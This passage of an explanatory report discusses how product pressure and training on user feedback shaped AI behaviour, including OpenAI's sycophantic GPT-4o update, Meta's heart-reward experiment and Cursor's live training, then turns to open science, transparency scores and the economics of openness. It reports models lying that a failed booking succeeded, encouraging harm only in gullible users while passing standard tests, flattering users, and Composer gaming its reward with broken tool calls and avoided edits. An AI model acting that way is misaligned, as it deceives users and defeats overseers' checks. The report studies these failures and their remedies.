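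A new signal can do this even if the combined reward still favours accuracy. Take the model from the earlier example, with flattery at 10 per cent before training and β at 0.05. Suppose the lab's main signal scores accuracy 0.2 higher than flattery (again an invented figure). Training on that signal alone cuts flattery to about 0.2 per cent. If the lab instead gives half the weight to users' approval, which scores flattery 0.1 higher than accuracy, the combined reward still scores accuracy 0.05 higher. But flattery now makes up about 4 per cent of answers, roughly twenty times its share in the version users had before.

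OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the update's sycophancy. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and people seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given a new version with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

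The company launched the update despite its testers' unease because users had liked it, and later described this as "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied heavily on users' approval, and a test of approval won't reveal a problem with flattery that users like.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

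Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those of deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the A/B tests look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy before each launch, give its testers' impressions more weight, and sometimes offer an early version to volunteers. These promises address the decision to launch more than the reward. The company called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not publish results from a version trained without the new ratings signal, so outsiders can't tell how much it contributed.

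Supporters of codesign can instead argue that the episode shows OpenAI needed a closer connection between research and product. The company had people studying emotional reliance, and they might have stopped the update if their work had been part of the launch process. But a closer connection would have helped only if these researchers had the authority to block the update despite good user numbers, which the expert testers did not have.

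### Experiments on training with user feedback

Researchers had warned of this danger before the GPT-4o update. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) repeatedly trained a small open-weight model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the assistant poorly when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of going.

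In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by harmful behaviour such as drug abuse or violence. The researchers made only 2 per cent of the users gullible enough to reward the chatbot for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, because those tests didn't resemble its conversations with the gullible users.

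The obvious remedies worked only partly. Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, but the therapy chatbot remained harmful. The examples improved its scores on the standard tests, which could have given a developer false confidence. They also used a second model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, and it stopped the booking assistant from lying. But the assistant then learned to steer people away from booking, which the second model was less likely to detect.

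These experiments show that the behaviour is possible, but not how common it would be in practice. They used simulated users designed to be exploitable and settings designed to bring out harm. Real gullible users would probably be harder for a model to identify.

Meta ran a similar experiment on real users the following year. People using its chat application can react to an answer with a heart, or "love", but do so for only about 0.1 per cent of messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The predicted-love reward had a weight of zero in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the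 aggressive one.

In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the moderate version received 9.7 per cent more hearts than the baseline, but its average helpfulness score fell by 4 per cent. The aggressive version received 28 per cent more hearts, and its average helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. Safety scores also fell. Hearts are so rare that a 28 per cent gain means only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers, which is small for such a loss of helpfulness.

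Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing the word "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of answers containing the word rose from 0.72 per cent in the baseline to 2.0 and 2.8 per cent in the two versions trained for hearts. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still talking. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

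Han and colleagues concluded that the moderate version struck a reasonable balance, and the main change they saw was a more cheerful tone. They did not test whether it agreed more readily with false beliefs, so the experiment provides little evidence about factual sycophancy. It is good evidence, however, that training on users' reactions can make a model less helpful and encourage it to game the measure. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where flattery could do more damage than in a request for a recipe.

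A lab's own reward model may do better than raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues used AI to help write 360 prompts meant to elicit answers that take over people's judgements or confirm their false beliefs. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each prompt, then chose among them with a standard Anthropic preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The chosen answers were about as likely to be disempowering as the rest, so the preference model did not favour such answers, as users apparently do, but it did not select against them either.

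### Training on live use

The company behind Cursor, an AI coding tool, has shortened the codesign loop to about five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor, 26 March 2026) describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) from user sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs tests to check that nothing important has got worse and releases the new version.

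The case for working this way is that a programmer is harder to simulate than a computer. Coding models usually train in artificial environments that reproduce files and commands well but leave out the person giving instructions. Speed also helps, because the data then comes from almost the same model that the company is training. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it is useful.

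In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the user's code, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and answers arrived 10.3 per cent faster. The gains are modest, but whether an edit stays in the code is a better measure than a heart, because programmers usually find out when an edit doesn't work.

Composer still learned to game its reward. At first the company threw out any training example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. The company fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since the reward never punished it for code it did not write. Engineers noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

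Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users than in a simulation, where a model that cheats just gets a higher score, because each attempt on real users becomes a kind of bug report. This is plausible for coding, but it assumes that the reward captures what users want, and in both cases it didn't. The company found the second fault by monitoring how often Composer made edits, which is easy to count. A gradual increase in agreement with people's bad ideas would be much harder to spot. Many flaws in code also take a long time to appear, so an edit with a security hole can count as a success for years.

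### Revenue, launch dates and research

Even if a lab never trains on users' ratings, its need to sell products can affect its research, for example by influencing which faults it fixes. When Claude 2.1 refused harmless requests, users were annoyed and Anthropic had good reason to respond. But people enjoy flattery, and Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy as long as it brings users back. A lab that takes its research problems from its products will hear much more about faults that irritate people than about ones they like.

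Launch dates can also cut research short. In 2024, Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling AI far more capable than people, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 employees working on the safety of AGI remained. He said the others had individually given up as the company focused more on products.

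Fortune (2024) reported in October, citing sources familiar with the matter, that OpenAI gave staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. A short test can be adequate, but nine days leaves little time to investigate anything unexpected. According to the same report, Murati often had to settle arguments between OpenAI's safety researchers and its commercial team. She then founded a company that presents codesign as a principle, so the experience evidently did not persuade her that research and products should be separate.

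Commercial interests may also influence which results the public sees. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which draws on reporting by Wired, covers accusations that OpenAI censored its own economic research to play down the harm AI might do. Tom Cunningham, an economist at the company, left in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on what the team could publish. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Wired's sources said at least one other team member had left.

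The accusation comes from departing staff and unnamed sources, and companies sometimes have good reasons to hold back a paper, such as weak results. Outsiders can't judge which explanation is right without seeing the unpublished work. Still, the accusation fits Strauss and colleagues' finding that AI companies publish very little on the risks of their products in use.

These pressures do not depend on codesign, since a company could keep its researchers in a separate building and still rush their tests or block their papers. But codesign probably makes the pressure harder to resist, because researchers who share goals and deadlines with a product team have more to lose by delaying a launch. The disputes at OpenAI do not show whether this is true, because that would require comparing similar companies that organise research differently.

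### Possible remedies

Defenders of codesign can point out that, by OpenAI's account, its tests missed GPT-4o's sycophancy but users exposed it within about three days. That fault was obvious and affected a very large number of people at once. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, however, a chatbot harmed only the users who would give it positive feedback for doing so, and few of them would have complained.

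Slow changes in data from real use are also hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common among the Claude conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. They could not tell whether this was because the models had changed, because users had become more willing to confide in Claude, or because different people were leaving ratings.

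Another reply, that revenue will push labs towards accuracy because paying customers want it, seems to hold only when customers can check the work. Programmers can check code by running it, and Cursor's results give the reply some support, since its users kept more of the code and complained less. Paying for advice about a quarrel with a friend doesn't give the customer any such test, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the chatbot that made them more certain they were right.

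A lab could also give a separate safety team the power to stop a launch. OpenAI's promise to block launches over bad behaviour is a step in this direction. Such a power might well have stopped the April update, since some testers already had doubts. But no one has published a comparison of launches with and without such a rule, and it would work only if people noticed the fault. Automatic vetoes during training have a mixed record, as the booking assistant's change of tactics showed.

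Labs can try to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. In the invented example, a penalty of 0.1 would cancel flattery's advantage and keep its share at 10 per cent. They proved that the right penalty prevents any increase in sycophancy while changing the rest of the training as little as possible. They have not tested this version, but cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The method requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which people often express through tone or omission. A model could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

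It would be simpler to have someone other than the user rate the answers. Users may believe the misconception in their own question, so Shapira and colleagues suspect that users' ratings produce more sycophancy than independent raters' do. They have not tested this either. A model would also be less able to tailor its flattery to independent raters, because it usually knows nothing about them. But the more a lab relies on outside raters, the less it learns from how people use its product, and learning from use was the purpose of codesign.

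OpenAI first responded in April 2025 by promising to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. People may come to regret advice they liked at the time, but waiting longer for a rating helps only if they discover the mistake in the meantime. In Sharma and colleagues' data, users who had sent messages that Claude drafted and showed signs of regret rated those conversations well below average. Conversations in which users had come to believe something false still received above-average ratings, apparently because the users had not noticed.

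Long-term measures are also harder to build. Han and colleagues warn that signals such as whether someone returns to a product are difficult to predict from a single answer. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to remain active users. Hearts were thus already their best available guide to long-term use, yet training on them led Meta's model to say goodbye. A direct measure of return visits might not have been much better, because people who talked to Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot were also more willing to come back to it.

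## What open science shares and what it leaves closed

A developer can release a model's weights but keep its training data secret, or publish a paper about a model that nobody outside the company can use. Both are forms of open science, but what a developer shares affects whether outsiders can understand a model, check claims about it, reproduce it from scratch, alter it or run it.

### Open weights, open source and transparency

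People often call a model open source when they can only download its weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, requires more. People must be free to use, study, modify and share a system, which takes its training code and enough information about its data to reproduce it meaningfully, according to Armilla's *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, compared 16 notable open releases with this definition for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). None came with the required information about training data.

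In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), the computer scientist James Landay calls releasing only the weights "open distribution". His institute reserves the term "open source" for models that meet the "Open Science" standard, the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework. The standard requires developers to release the code, the tools and either the training data or a thorough account of it that others can audit. Open science as a practice is broader than that, since a lab can share a useful idea or a failed experiment without releasing a model.

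Transparency concerns what a company tells the public about its work. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) distinguishes transparency from openness, which it defines as public access to at least a model's weights. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, keeps its model's weights private but disclosed what the model cost to build. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model but earned no points in the index for information about how people use it.

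### What outsiders can do with each part

A paper lets other researchers understand an idea and try it on their own models. Landay points out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from published research that other labs could question and build on. But papers often leave out details that affect their results, so readers may need the code to check those results.

Publishing negative results saves other labs from repeating failed experiments. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $2 million spent searching for good training settings, as much as the final pre-training run cost. A lab that knew which settings had failed could avoid some of that expense. Negative results also make successes easier to judge. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, for example, reported that their simulation had not beaten the simplest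 forecast on average. A lab that read only about the cases where the simulation did better could easily have trusted it too much.

Developers publish test scores as evidence of what their models can do. To check a score, outsiders need access to the model, the test's code and its exact wording. They also need to know whether the training data included the questions, because the model may have memorised the answers. Arb Research and several universities studied this problem using the training data and checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). They showed that even paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate apparent progress, according to Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026).

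Commercial developers rarely make such checks possible. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues assessed, 12 published tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. Only IBM released enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests.

Training code shows how a developer built a model, including choices that a paper might omit. With the training data and enough computing power, outsiders can use the code to reproduce the model or build one that differs in a single respect. The data also helps them find out why a model behaves as it does. If a model keeps repeating a false medical claim, for instance, they can search the data for that claim. They can then use checkpoints saved during training to see when the model started repeating the claim,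 and restart training from an earlier checkpoint to test whether different data prevents the error.

With only a model's final weights, researchers can run it, alter it and study its internal activity, but they have no record of its training data. They could discover that a medical model treats two groups of patients differently and still be unable to trace the cause.

Outsiders can learn from usage data what people do with a model and what goes wrong. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents to see what 13 organisations had published. It found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how often harms and serious incidents occur. Developers that host their own models can gather such information without compromising privacy, but reporting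 on open models is harder in practice. A developer that releases weights may therefore have less usage data to share.

A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's model spec, helps outsiders tell whether a surprising answer is a fault or what the developer intended. They still need tests or usage data to find out whether the model follows the specification in practice.

### What a developer can take back

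Tse and colleagues observed that a company cannot close an open model, and the same is true of anything else that people can copy. A journal can retract a paper, but its readers still know the idea. A developer that finds private information in a public dataset can delete its own copy, but other people may keep theirs, and models already trained on the data may have memorised some of it. Usage data therefore needs particular care, because a leak would hurt the users who wrote the messages.

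Developers keep more control if they provide supervised access instead of copies. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), IBM was the only company in the index to let outside parties such as auditors see its training data. A company can later end this access, but auditors will still know what they learned from it.

A company can also share less about its next model. Wan and colleagues based Mistral's score on an open-weight model, Mistral 7B, in 2024 and on a closed one, Medium 3, in 2025. Anyone who had downloaded the older model could keep using it, but it would gradually become less representative of what the company was building.

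### Olmo, a fully documented model

Ai2 comes closest to sharing everything that goes into a model. Its *Research principles* commit it to openness, community, scientific method, human-centred work and sustainability. Openness comes first, and Ai2 promises full access to its data, code, documentation and research under permissive licences. Openness also supports some of the other principles, because publishing methods and data lets other scientists check Ai2's work, and building in the open reduces duplicated effort that harms the environment.

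Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (weights). Ai2's *Olmo 3* argues that developers should share the whole "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency needed to create and modify a model. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, written by a member of the team, adds that each model comes with training logs and a detailed technical report. In Ai2's tests, the larger reasoning model narrowed the gap to the best open-weight models of similar size, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, after training on about a sixth as much data. Full openness evidently did not prevent Ai2 from building a competitive model of that size.

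Even when a model can be reproduced in principle, the computing may be too expensive. After releasing Olmo 3, Ai2 resumed a reinforcement learning run on the 32-billion-parameter model and trained it for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, the chips used for AI. The result was an improved model, Olmo 3.1, released in December 2025. The extra training alone took about 113,000 GPU-hours, more than many university groups could afford. They could still inspect the data or run a smaller experiment from one of the checkpoints.

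Ai2's newest language models take less computing power to reproduce. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, describes five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Pre-training the smallest takes about a day on a single machine with eight GPUs, while the largest needs 16 such machines for about a week. Because Ai2 trained all five with the same recipe, researchers can isolate the effect of size. They can also study how each model learned, using 1,707 checkpoints saved during training. In a separate announcement, Ai2 said it was also releasing training logs and shorter experiments with the models' design, which show some of the alternatives it tried.

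Ai2 fitted a trend line to the benchmark scores of the four smaller Olmicro models and used it to predict the score of the largest. The prediction was within 0.3 points of the real score, which suggests that experiments on the smaller models can be a good guide to the largest. It is less certain that they would be useful for predicting the behaviour of a model like Inkling, which has about 360 times as many parameters as the largest Olmicro. Landay wants universities to build and study leading-edge systems themselves because some behaviour appears only at large scale.

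Even the model flow covers only how to make and modify a model, not how people use it.

### Inkling, Claude and OpenAI's proofs

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, change and sell it. The company trained the model on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video but gave little detail about the data's sources, which it described as the open internet, public data repositories and third parties. It added that some of the content might have intellectual property protection. Outsiders can run and alter Inkling but cannot reproduce it or search its training data for test questions.

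Inkling has an open-source software licence, Apache 2.0, but it doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's standard for an open-source model because Thinking Machines Lab has published too little about its training data. The company's founding statement promised datasets to help outside research on alignment, which is a narrower commitment than publishing everything it trains on, so it has not clearly broken its word.

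Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private but practises open science when it publishes its methods for interpretability, the study of how a model's internal activity produces its behaviour. Other researchers can try these methods on Olmo or Inkling, and if a method works there, they have good reason to trust it. They still cannot check many of Anthropic's findings about Claude unless the company gives them access.

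In October 2026 OpenAI published mathematical proofs found by a model it had not released. A computer can check the proofs step by step, so anyone can confirm that they are correct without trusting OpenAI, and mathematicians can build on them. Very little AI research can be checked this way, because the evidence for a claim about a model usually lies in the model itself. A correct proof is all the evidence a theorem needs, but it reveals little about the AI research behind it. It doesn't show how the model found the proof, how many attempts failed or how much help people gave, and outsiders cannot repeat the search without the model.

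### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford and other American universities have scored AI companies on transparency since 2023. In the latest edition, published in December 2025, Wan and colleagues assessed 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover how a company built its main model, including the data and computing power it used. Another 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards, including how people use the model and how the company deals with misuse.

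The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven did. They compiled reports on six more from public information, using an AI agent to help search. Two people scored each indicator separately, agreed 89.4 per cent of the time, and settled the rest through discussion. Companies could respond to their draft scores and provide more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

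| Company | Model | Weights | Score in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | 95 | Up 31 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | 72 | Up 16 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | 66 | Down by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | 46 | Down 5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 41 | Down 6 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | 39 | Down 2 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | 35 | Down 14 |
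| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 32 | New |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | 31 | Down 29 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | 26 | New |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | Closed | 18 | Down 37 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | 14 | New |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | 14 | New |

The five companies with open weights averaged 50 points, and the eight with closed weights averaged 35. IBM accounts for most of this difference, since the other four open-weight companies averaged 39. The median score was 32 for the open-weight group (DeepSeek's score) and 37 for the closed group. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba scored poorly despite releasing their weights.

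This is less surprising given that only one of the 100 indicators is about releasing weights. DeepSeek earned 44 per cent of the points for information about training compute, while Anthropic and OpenAI earned none. But DeepSeek earned nothing for information on the model's use, its effects on society or monitoring after release. Anthropic earned 60 per cent of the points on usage data. Someone who wants to know how a company built its model could reasonably rank these companies differently from someone who wants to know how people use it.

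The total also weights every indicator equally. Publishing a log of changes to a model, which all 13 companies did, counts as much as describing the training data well enough for others to replicate it, which only IBM did. A company can also earn a point by stating that it lacks some information and naming who has it. The index is a good measure of how many topics a company covers, but a rougher guide to how much outsiders can learn from its disclosures.

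Companies have reasons for withholding information. Google told the researchers that exact figures for computing power could expose trade secrets and help attackers. Anthropic said the information for 27 indicators was proprietary. Copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from naming their training data. Wan and colleagues nevertheless think that how much a company discloses depends largely on its own choices, because IBM earned every point for disclosing how it built its model while Midjourney and Mistral earned none.

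The comparison may understate how much a frontier lab would lose by being open. IBM's model cost about $10 million to build and Writer's $7 million to $8 million, so their methods were probably worth less to rivals than those behind a leading system. Both companies also sell mainly to businesses, which may want evidence about a model before they build on it. Wan and colleagues themselves note that the models thought to have used the most computing power came from the most secretive developers.

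The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two editions measured different things. The researchers introduced 55 new indicators, reworked 36 and kept nine unchanged. They also made some indicators stricter. A company could previously earn a point for broadly describing what its model could do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

The set of companies also changed, and the four newcomers pulled the average down with a mean score of only 21.5 points. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by only about 5 or 6 points, roughly a third of the overall drop.

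Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is especially hard to interpret. The company wrote its own report in 2024, but the researchers had to compile one for it in 2025, and the reports they compiled scored about half as high on average as those companies wrote themselves. Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is better evidence of growing secrecy, because Meta prepared its own report both times. Stanford HAI notes that Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

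Some companies also withheld information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Wan and colleagues expect disclosure about training data to improve because the European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of it and penalties are due to apply from August 2026.

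## Whether published research makes AI better understood and safer

How much AI companies' secrecy harms safety depends on what people do with research once it is public. Supporters of publishing usually argue that it leads more people to check a result and build on it, so they find errors and develop better safety methods sooner. They also argue that these gains outweigh the help that publication gives to rivals and to dangerous progress. Economists have good evidence that publishing leads more people to check and build on results, although that evidence comes from biology and electronics.

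### Genes, mice and telephone patents

Open research may attract more follow-up work simply because scientists publish their most promising results. To rule this out, economists look for natural experiments, in which an outside event opens some knowledge and leaves similar knowledge closed.

*Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Heidi Williams, 2012) draws on evidence from the race to sequence the human genome. The public Human Genome Project let anyone use the genes it sequenced. Celera, a private company, released a draft genome in 2001 and restricted the use of 1,682 genes, about 6 per cent of the total, that the public project had not yet sequenced. Academics could study these genes for free, but anyone who wanted to sell a product based on them had to negotiate a licence. The restriction on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, and the project had sequenced all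 of them by 2003.

By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on how each Celera gene affects people's traits or health, compared with 2.1 for other genes from the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3 per cent of the Celera genes and 5.4 per cent of the others. These gaps exaggerate the effect, because the public project had given priority to genes with known medical value. Williams therefore also tracked what happened to each gene when its restriction ended, and compared the Celera genes that became free in 2002 with those freed in 2003. Earlier scientific interest in a gene did not predict which year it became free. Williams estimates that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 per cent. Scientists' knowledge of the genes freed in 2003 still lagged several years later.

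Williams measured only the harm the restrictions did once the genes had been sequenced, so the study does not show that the world would have been better off without Celera. The prospect of exclusive rights may have led Celera to sequence the genome, and after the company announced its plans, the public project moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) studied research on genetically engineered mice. DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of making these mice and strictly limited academic use. In the late 1990s it signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health under which it gave academics free licences and gave up any claim on their later discoveries. Scientists who use such a mouse normally cite the paper that introduced it, so Murray and colleagues compared citations to the papers on 130 affected mice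 with those for about 2,000 others.

Annual citations to the affected papers rose by 30 per cent relative to the rest. The increase was 22 per cent in the first three years and 43 per cent after that, so it was not just a rush of delayed projects. Most of the increase came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had not cited the paper before rose by 38 per cent, while the 13 per cent rise among those who had could have been due to chance. The new work also covered a wider range of topics. In the published version of the study, Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues (2016) found that scientists did not make fewer new mice, although losing control over who used them might have discouraged them.

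The third natural experiment began in 1956, when an antitrust settlement forced the Bell System, America's dominant telephone company, to license all its existing patents for free. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other companies and found a lasting increase in inventions that built on Bell's. VoxEU's summary of the research, *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation*, puts the increase at 17 per cent over the first five years, or about 1,000 extra citations in other companies' patents. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of it. The increase occurred only outside telecommunications, perhaps because Bell still dominated that industry and newcomers saw little point in inventing things for it.

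### What carries over to AI

These studies give good reason to expect that publishing AI research leads to more research, much of it by people unknown to the original lab. The effect may be even larger in AI, because closed labs often keep their training methods secret, so outsiders cannot study them at all. In all three cases studied, outsiders could already see the knowledge, since patents are public and Celera let anyone look at its genome, and what they gained was the right to use it more freely.

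A biologist with an ordinary laboratory can work with a newly available research mouse, but the cost of computing will probably restrict newcomers in AI to cheaper kinds of research.

The studies also concern knowledge that already existed when it was opened, so they provide little evidence about whether a company would pay for research that it expected to give away. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, takes this concern seriously, but notes that openness can help a lab hire, because good researchers prefer employers who let them publish and build their reputations. Bostrom's best guess is that a lab that chooses to be more open speeds up progress, while requiring the whole industry to be open could speed it up or slow it down.

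Most importantly, the studies counted papers, tests and patents, and more of these is usually good. In AI, follow-up work includes ways to make systems more powerful as well as ways to make them safe, so a 30 per cent increase in both would not necessarily make anyone safer.

### Safety research on open models

Bostrom gives two reasons why outsiders might contribute more to safety than to capabilities. First, a lab gets clearer feedback on whether its system works than on whether it is safe, so it can more easily fool itself about safety. Outsiders who do not share the lab's assumptions can correct its mistakes. Second, everyone benefits from safety whether or not they paid for it, so researchers without a product to sell may be more willing than a company to work on it.

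Outside researchers do use open models to study safety. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the release of DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. The paper also reviews work on removing dangerous material from training data, a safety method that is especially useful for open models. Fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals, but restoring knowledge the model never acquired should be harder.

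Results on filtering training data are mixed. O'Brien and colleagues developed a multi-stage filter that needs less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the model. It greatly reduced what models knew about topics related to biological weapons, though it also discarded many harmless documents. But Wallace and colleagues found that filtering did not work for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on the details of the filtering. Removing a whole field of science seems to have a more durable effect than removing a narrow topic or examples of a tendency such as toxicity. They cannot compare the methods precisely because developers often do not publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used for filtering. Open weights let researchers discover the disagreement, but they also need developers to share their methods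 to resolve it.

Some research on sycophancy has also relied on openly released models. Shapira and colleagues could test reward models because some developers had made theirs public. Williams, Carroll and colleagues could train their harmful therapy chatbot because Meta had released the weights of a Llama model. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers might not have allowed that experiment, although researchers have used such services to show that fine-tuning can remove a closed model's safeguards.

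Williams, Carroll and colleagues identified the danger and published their results before OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, but OpenAI did not act on the warning. Publication can speed up the discovery of a problem without speeding up the solution, since outside researchers cannot change a closed lab's product or decide when it launches.

It is also unclear how much sooner outsiders find such problems than a lab's own staff would. OpenAI's own researchers, for example, discovered calculator hacking in the company's data. Nobody has studied AI safety the way Williams studied genes, by comparing similar models whose developers shared different amounts.

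### Inkling's debt to other open models

Thinking Machines Lab has benefited from other developers' openness. The company says that Inkling's architecture, the arrangement of the model's parts, draws on DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from China. Xiao Yu reports this in *OpenAI前女CTO创业发布首款AI模型* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Inkling contains many small networks called experts. Each piece of text passes through 6 of 256 specialised experts and two that process everything, according to the company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026). This saves computing because most of the model is idle at any moment.

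Axios reports that the company trained Inkling's weights from scratch but also used distillation from other models. After pre-training, it fine-tuned Inkling on examples generated by open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka notes that this was only the start of the final training phase. Most of that phase's computing went into reinforcement learning, in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at tasks. The Decoder reports that Cursor built its coding model on Kimi K2.5, so at least two American companies have used the same Chinese model to help make their products.

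Inkling is good evidence that AI developers build on what others share, and it illustrates how sharing helps followers catch up. It was the first model its developer released, and the company had learned from Kimi K2.5 and other models. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, the company reports that Inkling scored 77.6 per cent, slightly above Kimi K2.5's 76.8 per cent. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 scored 95 per cent, so open research had not brought Inkling level with the leaders, perhaps partly because the leaders share less of what they know.

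Borrowing could also spread flaws. Bostrom warns that if labs work from the same code and algorithms, their systems may all fail in the same way. Inkling does not seem to have picked up Kimi K2.5's weaker resistance to harmful requests. On the adversarial part of FORTRESS, a safety test, Inkling scored 78 per cent and Kimi K2.5 scored 54.1 per cent. But refusals are easy to test, and a subtler fault in Kimi's examples could have passed into Inkling unnoticed.

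### A closer race

Bostrom expects openness to do more good than harm in the near term. It lets more people use existing techniques cheaply, and the faster progress it brings should have broad economic benefits. The main objection concerns the period just before someone builds AI far more capable than people.

If every lab has the same algorithms and code, a lab can stay ahead only through its computing power and data. More labs will then be close to the front, and the leader cannot pause without losing its place. Bostrom gives the example of a method for controlling an AI that takes six months to design, install and test once the rest of the system is finished. A leader in a close race may be unable to spare the time, and may also reject a safety measure that makes its system slower. Having more labs near the front also makes it more likely that one of them will go ahead without adequate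 safeguards.

Suppose a lab is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival. It can spend up to 12 months on safety work and still finish first. If publishing its methods shrinks that lead to 3 months, it can spend at most 3. Bostrom's six months of work would fit within the longer lead but not the shorter one, unless outsiders' help cut the remaining work to 3 months or less.

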